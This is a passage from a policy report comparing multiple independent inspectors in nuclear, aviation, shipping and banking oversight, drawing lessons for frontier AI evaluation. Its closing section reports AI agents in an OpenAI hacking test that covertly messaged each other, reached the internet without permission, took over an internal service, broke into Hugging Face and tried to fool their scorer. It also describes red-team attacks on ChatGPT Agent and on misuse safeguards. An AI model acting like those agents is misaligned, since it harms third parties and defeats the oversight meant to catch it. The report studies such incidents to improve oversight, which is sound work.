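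The quality auditors praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning the lid, but the auditors hadn't looked at the lid, watched the cleaning or seen the video. In the video, some of the people inspecting the lid were astonished by "mountains" of acid deposits. Workers had stopped cleaning before all the deposits were gone, partly to keep to the plant's restart schedule.

The NRC task force concluded that by spring 2000 the resident inspectors had most, and perhaps all, of the information they needed. The senior inspector knew about acid on the lid but considered it insignificant and didn't tell his supervisor. The supervisor had recorded the clogged coolers and filters in his daily log for about three years. In 2001 a visiting NRC team read a one-line summary of the company's report on the lid and chose not to investigate. The full report described red-brown deposits and about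 15 gallons of leakage.

The inspectors also had a misleading safety limit. The NRC allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unknown sources, and the plant's total was well below that after mid-1999. The company later estimated that the leak responsible for the hole was only 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the limit. The NRC introduced colour-coded ratings in 2000, and Davis-Besse received only green, the best, until workers found the hole.

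Because Davis-Besse had a good reputation, the NRC's short-staffed regional office spent less time on it and focused on plants it considered worse. In Gujarat, inspectors who could choose their targets tended to find the worst polluters, but at the NRC the same freedom led inspectors away from the plant with the hole. The NRC had a procedure for inspecting plants' controls on acid corrosion, but used it at only 15 reactors in ten years and cancelled it in September 2001 for lack of use.

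Another inspector might not have helped, because most of those involved relied on the company's explanation. This was a common-cause failure. But the task force also found that inspectors had missed chances to question the explanation. For example, the company blamed leaking joints above the lid even after a 1999 inspection had found none leaking.

After cracks appeared at a French reactor in 1991, the French authorities required operators to remove the insulation over the reactor lid and examine the tubes at every refuelling, and operators began replacing lids. The NRC knew about the French cracks but considered the danger low, and it had no duty to explain why it disagreed with the French regulator.

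#### The delayed shutdown

The NRC nearly closed Davis-Besse before anyone found the hole. In 2001, after large cracks turned up in tubes at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their own tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown the following spring. The six other reactors from the same manufacturer all had cracked tubes, and NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down.

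NRC officials thought they needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown, but they couldn't get that proof without shutting the reactor down. They compromised on a mid-February 2002 shutdown after FirstEnergy offered precautions such as running the reactor slightly cooler. GAO found that the NRC had underestimated the risk of waiting, and that even this low estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepted. The NRC took more than a year to explain its decision.

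In 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that its employees had knowingly given the NRC false information while arguing to delay an inspection, and it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. The false information partly excuses the NRC, but the agency already had enough evidence to justify an inspection. By waiting for certainty, it gave the benefit of the doubt to the company with the most to lose from a shutdown.

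#### What changed afterwards

The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The NRC required more thorough examinations of reactor lids and taught its inspectors about acid corrosion. FirstEnergy replaced the lid and the plant's management. The two-year shutdown cost the company about $640 million, roughly ten times the cost of an ordinary refuelling, which gave other operators a strong financial reason to inspect their own lids.

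The NRC was less willing to change how it made decisions. It rejected GAO's advice to write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant. It also rejected GAO's advice to develop a way of spotting early signs that an operator was becoming careless, arguing that this would draw it into managing plants. That is a real danger, since a regulator that helps run a plant may find it hard to criticise the results. But the NRC could have looked for signs of carelessness without telling managers what to do, and in 2006 it added companies' safety culture to its inspections.

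### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

A new aircraft design needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before airlines can fly it. Federal law allows the FAA to delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. Since 2009, Boeing has had a unit that reviews designs, witnesses tests and approves results on the FAA's behalf. The arrangement is called an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Members of the unit apply the FAA's rules, but Boeing pays them and decides on their careers.

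Delegation gives the FAA expertise it would struggle to hire. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. American airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025. Pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit, but the record makes it hard to argue that delegation is always reckless.

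Delegation can grow during a project, however. Boeing and the FAA divided the approval of the 737 MAX into separate plans. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 plans, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

### Who knew about the 737 MAX software?

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and moved part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and allowed it to move the same part by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so if that sensor failed, it could push the nose down repeatedly.

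Knowledge of these facts was scattered. The House Transportation Committee's final report (2020) describes a 2012 Boeing simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a four-second response. Four employees with delegated FAA authority knew about the test, and none reported it to the FAA. Another employee with that authority asked in 2015 whether the failure of one sensor could cause trouble, but Boeing kept the design.

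The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew MCAS had become more powerful, but that key certification engineers and the group that set pilots' training requirements did not. That group had agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions.

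In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, and a Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency reminded pilots of an emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157.

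Holding individuals responsible proved difficult. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training group, but a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. The settlement punished the company but didn't establish which of the many people with part of the information should have told the FAA.

### The 2020 law and Europe's second opinion

Congress kept delegation but restricted it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people who join a manufacturer's ODA unit, and it can't delegate decisions about critical new features until it has reviewed the assumptions behind them. Manufacturers must disclose important safety information about systems such as MCAS. The law also protects unit members who talk directly to the FAA. By contrast, when a worker at OpenAI approaches Apollo's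 team, the company is included in the conversation.

Boeing still had influence over the people who check its work after the law passed. An expert panel ordered by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised their unit to make retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved the MAX in 2017, relying largely on the FAA's work, as agreements between the two allow. After the crashes, EASA reviewed the flight controls itself and flew its own tests. It let the aircraft return to service in January 2021, about two months after the FAA did, with some different conditions. For instance, it allowed pilots to silence a distracting alarm that a faulty sensor could set off, and it pressed Boeing to develop an additional source of the data MCAS used.

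The first European approval had added little protection against the FAA's mistakes because it depended on the same information. The second was a separate check, and the extra two months it took seem reasonable after 346 deaths. EASA could insist on this check because Boeing needed its permission to sell aircraft to European airlines. In that respect, EASA's position was closer to the EU AI Office's than to UK AISI's.

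### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Everybody survived. Boeing workers had opened the plug at the factory so that others could repair nearby rivets. They closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. They also failed to create the required record of opening it, so no quality inspector knew to check it.

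In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate airlines, issued its findings on the door plug that blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024. It blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and supervision of its workers, and found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had contributed to the accident. Boeing had repeatedly broken its own rules for removing parts, and the FAA's inspections and audits hadn't identified the pattern or made Boeing correct it. The NTSB asked the FAA to improve its records so that inspectors could see when a problem recurred.

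Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, admitted to Congress in 2024 that the agency had been too "hands-off" and had relied too much on auditing paperwork. The FAA put more inspectors in the factories and limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. In 2019 it had already taken back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787.

The FAA then began to restore some of Boeing's authority. In 2025 it renewed the company's ODA for three years from June. From late September, it let Boeing issue final certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing the rest. This was a sensible way to test delegation, because the FAA could compare the faults found in Boeing's weeks with those found in its own. That same month, however, it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations that included pressuring an ODA member.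 According to the FAA, another employee had urged the member to approve a MAX that the member considered non-compliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

### What separated the successes from the failures?

Inspectors who stay on site can notice recurring problems, such as a filter that clogs every week. But the two resident inspectors at Davis-Besse, who had only one reactor to watch, needed more time and better training to understand what they saw. METR's six people at Anthropic must follow a whole company and models that change much faster than a reactor. NRC inspectors also have a legal right to remain, whereas Apollo's team will leave OpenAI after four months.

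Peer pressure among nuclear companies worked best when a regulator could act on the same problem. American AI developers have no regulator comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They may depend on each other's safety to some extent, since one company's disaster could bring strict laws for all of them. But a disaster at OpenAI could also send its customers to Anthropic, whereas nuclear companies traditionally had their own territories and gained little from a neighbour's failure.

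Competition would also make INPO's inspections hard to copy. Oil & Gas Journal pointed out that an oil-industry version would raise concerns about antitrust law and trade secrets, and that oil companies are more numerous and varied than nuclear operators. Frontier AI developers are few and so easier to organise, but none would want a rival's engineers reading its training records for six weeks. Independent specialists could read the records instead, and the companies could share accident reports without revealing how they train their models.

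In *Safety is not proprietary*, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling called for more effective government oversight and a change in the industry's safety culture after the 2010 spill. Claims Journal reports that the commission's co-chairman wanted any body modelled on INPO to supplement strong federal regulation. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* after studying seven American security regimes. They expect an industry-run certification scheme for AI security to have weaker requirements than a government one, because strict requirements would discourage companies from joining. They also think developers might follow the rules more sincerely if they had helped to write them.

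Finally, somebody has to put all the evidence together. The NRC and the FAA both had the legal authority to do this, but their staff each had only part of the information and accepted explanations that looked reasonable in isolation. OpenAI's engineers made a similar mistake with the unauthorised network traffic they noticed in May 2026. For AI, one body could keep a list of unexplained events from developers, cloud providers and auditors. It would need technical staff to investigate them and a rule against closing a case just because the developer's explanation is plausible.

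## How have several independent inspectors worked in shipping and banking?

In shipping and American banking, several inspectors with separate mandates examine the same ship or bank, and some can act without asking the others. No single authority can overrule the rest, as the NRC could for reactors and the FAA could for aircraft. The inspectors carry out thousands of inspections a year, so researchers have been able to measure what an extra one achieves.

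### Who inspects a ship?

A merchant ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it. That country, the flag state, is responsible for making the ship meet international safety rules. Owners can register almost anywhere, and many choose countries such as Panama, Liberia or Malta, which earn fees from registering ships.

Most flag states leave the technical work to classification societies, private organisations such as Lloyd's Register and Italy's RINA. The societies set standards for hulls and machinery and check that ships meet them. The shipowner chooses the society and pays it. An owner without the society's certificate will struggle to find insurance or cargo.

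Countries where the ships docked didn't want to rely entirely on inspectors the owners had chosen. In 1982, 14 European countries agreed to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships, known as port state control. Other regions later made similar agreements. Insurers and the oil companies that hire tankers also send inspectors.

| Inspector | Who chooses it | What it can do about a bad ship |
|---|---|---|
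| Flag state | The shipowner, by registering there | Withdraw certificates or registration |
| Classification society | The shipowner | Withdraw its own certificate |
| Port state | Nobody, though the owner chooses the route | Detain the ship until the owner makes repairs |
| Insurer | The shipowner | Demand repairs, raise the price or refuse cover |
| Oil company | The company itself, before hiring a tanker | Refuse to hire it |

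RightShip's *The Inspection Iceberg* counts more than 77,400 port inspections of about 32,470 ships in 2025, or 2.4 per ship. More than half of the inspections found at least one deficiency. Port states detained the ship after 3.6% of inspections, and a detained ship lost 5.6 days on average. Port inspectors can therefore cost the owner money immediately without taking the ship out of service permanently, while CAISI and UK AISI have no similar penalty.

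### Does another inspection make a ship safer?

Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, analysed 4,080 observations from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001. The data included 874 repeated inspections, and inspectors reported 63% fewer deficiencies at a ship's next inspection.

Some of that fall probably reflects real repairs, because an owner who ignores faults risks having the ship detained at the next port. But a ship with an unusually large number of faults on one visit would tend to have fewer on the next even if the owner had done little. The next inspector may also have looked less carefully, knowing that a colleague had recently been aboard. A ship's age, type and flag all helped to predict its faults, so the owner's choice of flag state did give some information about the ship.

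Fewer deficiencies don't necessarily mean fewer accidents. Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, estimated how inspections affected a ship's chance of having an accident. They found a measurable effect on very serious casualties, which include lost ships and deaths, but not on less serious ones. The very serious casualties are the most important to prevent. No one has a result this strong for AI audits, where researchers have no comparable record of accidents.

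The same economists then compared different kinds of inspection in *Econometric analysis to differentiate effects of various ship safety inspections* (2008). Several inspection regimes might examine one ship within a short time, which they blamed on a lack of coordination and trust. The benefit of inspection could then be "easily saturated". This makes sense because a ship's condition usually changes little in two weeks, so the second inspector will mostly find what the first one did. Some ships can therefore have too many inspections while others have too few.

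Knapp and Franses recommended making the regimes' databases compatible, reviewing the rules for releasing detained ships and cooperating more on checking that owners had fixed their ships' faults. The last recommendation could matter more than the number of inspections, because if a port lets a ship leave on a promise of repairs elsewhere, someone at the next port needs to know about it.

Since 2011, European ports have used a shared database to decide when to inspect each ship. High-risk ships are inspected about every six months, while low-risk ones can go two or three years without a routine visit. This sends inspectors where they are more likely to find problems, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission followed the same reasoning when it spent less time at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

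Oil companies began sharing inspection reports on tankers in 1993. One inspector boards the ship, and each company reads the report and decides for itself whether to hire the tanker. Owners avoid repeated, nearly identical inspections, and no company has to accept another's decision. But if the inspector misses a cracked frame, every company that reads the report will miss it too.

### Who paid for the *Erika*?

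On 12 December 1999 the *Erika*, an old Maltese-flagged tanker, broke in two in a storm off Brittany. It was carrying heavy fuel oil for the French company Total. About 20,000 tonnes leaked, and some of it reached roughly 400 kilometres of coast.

RINA had renewed the ship's certificate in 1998, port inspectors had boarded it in its last years, and Total had vetted it before hiring it. Less than a month before the sinking, a RINA surveyor noted corrosion but let the ship keep sailing, with a closer examination due in January.

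RINA also issued safety certificates on Malta's behalf. In practice, the flag state and the classification society relied on the same surveyors, though they appeared to be two separate inspectors. In beta-factor model terms, they shared nearly all of their misses.

In January 2008 a criminal court in Paris convicted Total, RINA, the ship's owner and its manager of causing pollution. It fined Total and RINA €375,000 each and ordered the four to pay €192 million in damages, which the appeal court later raised to about €200 million. RINA argued that it had worked for Malta, the flag state, and so shared its immunity from prosecution, but the French courts rejected that defence. France's highest court upheld the convictions in September 2012. An international treaty on oil spills normally makes the shipowner pay and shields most other companies, but the court held that the treaty didn't protect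 Total and RINA because they had been reckless.

The judgments made a paid inspector share the cost of an accident it could have prevented, which is what reformers often want for AI auditors. The damages were large enough to matter to any classification society. But the final ruling came almost 13 years after the sinking, when the people who made the decisions had probably left their jobs.

Total was convicted even though the law hadn't required it to vet the ship. The trial court faulted it for vetting carelessly. A cautious company could conclude that it should vet properly, or that not vetting is safer. A cloud provider that volunteered to check its customers' AI safety tests could face the same choice. A duty to check, with a clear standard for how much checking is enough, would remove the advantage of not checking.

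Alongside lawsuits, the EU tightened port inspections and sped up the removal of single-hulled tankers. Under a 2009 regulation, the European Commission can fine classification societies, which must also maintain an independent body to check their quality systems. This nested oversight can take effect before a ship sinks.

### What happens when two bank supervisors take turns?

Researchers studying shipping have to compare ships that differ in many ways. The comparison is much cleaner in American banking, where two supervisors have taken turns judging the same banks.

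A bank chartered by an American state has a state supervisor and a federal one. The federal supervisor is the Federal Reserve if the bank belongs to the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails. To reduce paperwork, a 1994 law allowed the two supervisors to take turns examining a bank instead of both examining it each time. Examinations usually take place every 12 months, or every 18 at smaller banks.

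Examiners give each bank a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The letters stand for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating can raise the bank's insurance premiums and block a merger.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used these ratings from 1996 to 2010. Strict and lenient supervisors are normally hard to compare because risky banks may choose the lenient ones. Here, a fixed schedule determined which supervisor came next. If a bank's rating tended to worsen under federal examiners and improve under state examiners, its finances were unlikely to be the reason.

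That is what happened. The table shows the federal supervisors' share of rating changes, which would be about half if both supervisors were equally strict.

| Banks | Federal share of downgrades | Federal share of upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised by the Federal Reserve and a state | 73% | 35% |
| Supervised by the FDIC and a state | 60% | 46% |
| All | 62% | 45% |

Federal supervisors made 69% of the downgrades to 3 or worse. The gap was widest in the rating for management, where examiners have to use the most judgement. State supervisors partly reversed the federal downgrades, so a bank's average rating rose and fell repeatedly.

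The banks held more capital, recorded more overdue loans and reported lower profits when federal supervisors were in charge. The changes were modest, and the banks' lending grew at the same rate, so stricter supervision doesn't seem to have reduced the supply of credit. Some banks began adjusting their figures in the two quarters before the federal examiners were due. An AI developer that knows when the strict evaluator is coming could prepare in the same way.

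#### Did the leniency do any harm?

The gap between federal and state ratings was larger in states where more banks failed and where banks had repaid less of their bailout money from the 2008 financial crisis. Within the sample, a bank whose federal ratings had been harsher than its state ratings was more likely to get into severe trouble later. A one-standard-deviation increase in this gap raised the chance by 40%.

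These are correlations, so the lenient ratings may not have caused the trouble. Still, federal examiners seem to have noticed weaknesses that state examiners missed or chose not to penalise. The final version of *Inconsistent Regulators* is also more cautious than the 2013 draft, saying that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

Agarwal and colleagues also studied what changed when the two supervisors began taking turns. Before then, both had examined each bank in every cycle. The researchers compared the eight quarters before the change and the eight after it with the same period at similar banks whose supervision had stayed the same. Ratings became more lenient, and the banks held slightly less capital relative to their assets and reported fewer bad loans. Their costs also fell, which was the purpose of the law.

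Taking turns is weaker than checking together. Suppose the strict supervisor finds 80% of serious problems, the lenient one finds 50%, and their misses are independent. If both examine a bank every year, they find 90% of problems in the first year. If they alternate, they find 65% on average in the first year and don't reach 90% until the second. A problem at a bank may do only limited damage in that extra year, but frontier developers release several models a year, so if CAISI and UK AISI took turns, each model would get only one government test.

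Taking turns could still be efficient if the lenient supervisor did a quick check and the strict one a thorough check, like a nurse and a doctor. Agarwal and colleagues doubt this, because the lenient supervisor kept reversing the strict one's findings, which a nurse wouldn't do to a doctor. The state supervisors also became more lenient when the local economy was weak, which is when banks most needed a thorough examination.

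#### Why were the states softer?

State supervisors seem to have been more lenient mainly because of local jobs. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, its supervisors were about 50% more lenient compared with their federal counterparts. Forcing a bank to recognise its losses may also cause it to cut local lending, which state officials have more reason to worry about than federal ones. A national AI evaluator could be in a similar position if its government wants the country's developers to beat foreign rivals.

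States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were also closer to the federal standard. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference. This suggests that a small AI evaluator should focus on hiring experienced people and training them well before it tries to grow.

Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption as the explanation. States whose examiners more often moved to financial firms were stricter, contrary to the common suspicion that inspectors go easy on companies that might later hire them. They think those states had better examiners. AI evaluators and developers also hire from the same small group of people, and this result is a reason not to assume that every move between them makes an evaluator lenient.

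The study is a limited guide to AI. The two supervisors alternated only at banks rated 1 or 2, most of which were small, and they used the same rating scale. AI inspectors have no common scale, so neither developers nor the public can easily tell which inspectors are stricter.

### Washington Mutual: 545 findings and a good rating

Washington Mutual, or WaMu, was a Seattle savings bank with more than $300 billion in assets. It failed on 25 September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. Its main supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency for savings banks, and the FDIC insured its deposits.

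From 2005, WaMu moved into riskier mortgages. It often accepted borrowers' stated incomes without proof, and did so for 73% of its "option" mortgages, which let people pay less than the interest they owed. By 2007, it had 14 employees overseeing more than 34,000 outside brokers.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the main inspector of Washington Mutual (WaMu), saw most of these problems and did not leave the checking to other inspectors. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) counted 545 findings that the OTS sent to WaMu between 2003 and 2008. OTS examiners spent about 17,800 hours on the 2003 examination and 31,500 on the one that began in January 2007.

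Yet the OTS rated WaMu 2, or "fundamentally sound", every year from 2001 to 2007. Examiners explained the rating by saying that the bank was making money and borrowers were repaying their loans, even though the agency's handbook warned against treating profits as proof of safety. The OTS relied largely on WaMu's own system to track whether the bank had fixed the problems. The inspectors general reviewed eight of the system's reports and found only three with any sign that an examiner had checked and signed off particular findings.

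The OTS never took formal enforcement action over WaMu's lending. In March 2008 it asked the bank's board to pass a resolution instead, which a WaMu official drafted. Two OTS managers complained that the resolution required no specific corrections, but their regional director approved it. The OTS signed a stronger agreement on 7 September, less than three weeks before it closed the bank.

#### The insurer that needed permission to look

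The FDIC had an examiner assigned full-time to WaMu throughout this period. Its internal view of the bank worsened in 2004, in 2007 and twice in early 2008. This did not affect WaMu's deposit insurance premiums, which were based on the OTS's rating and the bank's capital. WaMu paid no premiums until 2007, partly because the law had barred the FDIC from charging banks in the safest category.

The FDIC needed the OTS's permission to send its own examiners into WaMu, under an agreement between the agencies. It first had to show that the bank was high-risk, which it couldn't determine without access. The FDIC asked for access every year from 2005 to 2008. The OTS resisted, telling the FDIC that it could rely on the OTS's work. It eventually let more examiners in but limited their review of home-loan files.

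The agencies also disagreed in 2008 about WaMu's rating, with the FDIC wanting a 4 and the OTS a 3. The OTS gave way on 18 September, a week before the bank failed. The FDIC had estimated that liquidating WaMu could cost about $41.5 billion, enough to empty its insurance fund, but JPMorgan Chase bought the bank and the fund lost nothing.

Senate investigators and inspectors general said the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had put more effort into keeping the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation from reining in Washington Mutual (WaMu) than into regulating the bank, according to American Banker's *Pitiful OTS Blamed for WaMu's Fall*. The Senate subcommittee obtained the agencies' emails and interviewed more than two dozen people for *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). WaMu supplied 12% to 15% of the OTS's fee income, which gave the agency a reason to keep the bank happy. InvestmentNews'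 *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu* reports that OTS director John Reich called WaMu his "biggest constituent".

The FDIC deserves some of the blame. It could have taken enforcement action itself but decided against it in 2008 because the procedure was too cumbersome. Its examiners, like the OTS's, had been reassured that borrowers were still paying. The inspectors general admit that nobody can know whether earlier enforcement would have saved the bank.

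The FDIC wanted to do more, and the OTS obstructed it. This differs from the failure that the volunteer's dilemma predicts, in which each inspector hopes another will do the work. A second AI inspector would need a right of access that doesn't depend on the first inspector's consent, and its conclusions would have to affect something, such as a licence or an insurance price. UK AISI lacked such a right when the White House asked developers to hold back their models.

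Supervisors' findings could still go without consequences after the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was abolished. Silicon Valley Bank, which California and the Federal Reserve supervised jointly, had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in 2023.

### Countrywide changes its supervisor

WaMu's managers had taken on riskier loans partly to compete with Countrywide Financial, a huge mortgage lender that WaMu's chief executive admired for its "excellent risk management". In 2007 Countrywide became a savings bank, which put it under OTS supervision.

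Countrywide was under growing pressure from its previous supervisors. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the official inquiry into the financial crisis, say that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was looking harder at Countrywide's property appraisals. The Federal Reserve had also criticised option mortgages, which made up about half of Washington Mutual's home loans. Countrywide could leave both supervisors for the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) by changing its legal form, and the OTS gained another large source of fees.

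The switch probably didn't cause Countrywide's collapse, since the company had already made most of its bad loans by then and agreed to sell itself to Bank of America within a year. But it shows that the freedom to choose an inspector does the most damage just after an inspector has started to object, because that is when a company has the strongest reason to leave.

Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 2010 and made it harder for a bank under formal enforcement action to switch regulators. AI developers can still replace an outside auditor without explanation when a contract ends. American public companies must promptly disclose a change of financial auditor and report any recent disagreements with the old one. A similar rule for AI developers would cost very little.

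### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators with the resident examiners whom regulators station at large banks. Both work inside the company for long periods, but their powers are much less alike.

The OCC or the Federal Reserve chooses a bank's resident examiners, and the bank can't have one removed for asking difficult questions. Anthropic chose METR and could presumably choose someone else later.

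American law also lets the OCC's examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the OCC can order changes or remove executives. METR's staff have access only because Anthropic agreed to it, and they can't give orders. Their position is closer to that of the FDIC's examiner at WaMu, who could see the risk rising but had no direct way to stop it.

METR can publish its findings, which is an advantage over the bank examiners. Examination reports on American banks are confidential to avoid starting a run by depositors, so Washington Mutual's customers couldn't read the 545 findings. AI developers have no depositors, so the public can learn about a problem while there is still time to put pressure on the company.

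Examiners who work inside a company can still miss problems or fail to act on them. OTS examiners had temporary offices at WaMu for parts of the year, according to the Senate subcommittee. Examiners who work alongside a company's staff may also come to see things the company's way. The OCC therefore usually moves the head of each large-bank team after about five years, and senior examiners must wait a year after leaving before working for a bank they supervised. No law imposes a similar wait on AI evaluators, and METR is probably too small to rotate its staff easily.

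Rotating inspectors can leave a team knowing less about the firm it inspects, as happened at JPMorgan Chase. In 2012 the bank lost about $6 billion on trades run from London, although the OCC and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York both had large teams of resident examiners at the bank. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2014 that the New York team had planned or been advised to do three examinations of the unit responsible between 2008 and 2010. It did none of them and didn't tell the OCC about the risks that had prompted them. The team then lost much of its knowledge of the bank when its members changed. An AI evaluator that rotates its staff should at least have those leaving give their successors and the other inspectors a list of the checks they didn't do.

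## What does the record of AI oversight so far show?

Researchers can compare thousands of inspected ships and banks, but for frontier AI they have only a handful of well-documented cases, most from the summer of 2026. Although these are too few to calculate how often oversight works, the companies and inspectors involved have published unusually detailed accounts of who found each problem, who should have found it, how long others waited to hear about it and what changed afterwards.

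### The flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 a CAISI team tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a web browser and other software on a customer's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and pose as the customer on websites where the customer had logged in. CAISI had studied the product before release but ran this test on the released version, so the flaws put customers at risk.

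CAISI's team first thought that OpenAI's other defences made the flaws harmless. It then found a way past those defences that worked about half the time. Finding it required knowledge of both ordinary computer security and AI agents. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The public learned of them on 12 September. Waiting until after the repair was reasonable, because announcing an unfixed flaw would have helped attackers.

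UK AISI also tested OpenAI's safeguards against the misuse of its models for biology, for instance to make a weapon. From May 2025, UK AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. It produced more than a dozen detailed reports, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI let the testers see unreleased safeguards and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, neither of which a real attacker would have. By the end, getting past the whole system took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack succeeded.

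No law required either institute to look for these problems. OpenAI was mainly responsible for its own product, but its testers had missed the two flaws. Most of the details come from OpenAI, though NIST also credits CAISI with identifying security problems at OpenAI and Anthropic. The case is good evidence that voluntary testing can work when the evaluator has rare skills and the repair is easy, but weaker evidence of what a developer would do if a repair meant delaying a major release.

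### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking tests of their hacking ability, with some safeguards turned off. OpenAI later published a technical report with a timeline of what its staff had noticed.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of incident response still didn't know how significant the messages were in early July |
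| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
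| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to compare evidence with Hugging Face | OpenAI realised that its agents were involved, and went public on 21 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

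Hugging Face itself found the break-in to its systems. It had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own agents. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff didn't realise their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face went public. OpenAI gives more credit to its alert of 19 July, but that alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's systems. Staff confirmed the connection to the Hugging Face break-in only after finding login credentials that Hugging Face had already identified as stolen.

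The Hugging Face breach is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, because the victim went to the police before OpenAI came forward. According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators had suspected that the summer's incidents were staged to advertise powerful products.

OpenAI's security staff had the job of noticing the problem. Like the inspectors at Davis-Besse, OpenAI's employees each had part of the evidence. Outside testing before release probably wouldn't have helped, because the model that caused most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

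On 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running that model. It has since begun cutting its research systems' routes to the internet. Under a new rule that addresses the mistake of 27 June, OpenAI expects staff to pause an experiment if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but an incident is much easier to catch when you already know what happened.

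#### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days on site over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

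OpenAI's report, published on the same day, says the agents were looking for the answers to their test, but METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they had already worked out how to produce the required answers. They didn't do so because they expected the scorer to read their records and fail them for cheating. METR understands that OpenAI didn't use such a check, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

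To prevent another incident, a company that thinks its agents are trying to get the answers will hide the answers better, but that would do little to stop agents that already have the answers and are trying to fool the scorer.

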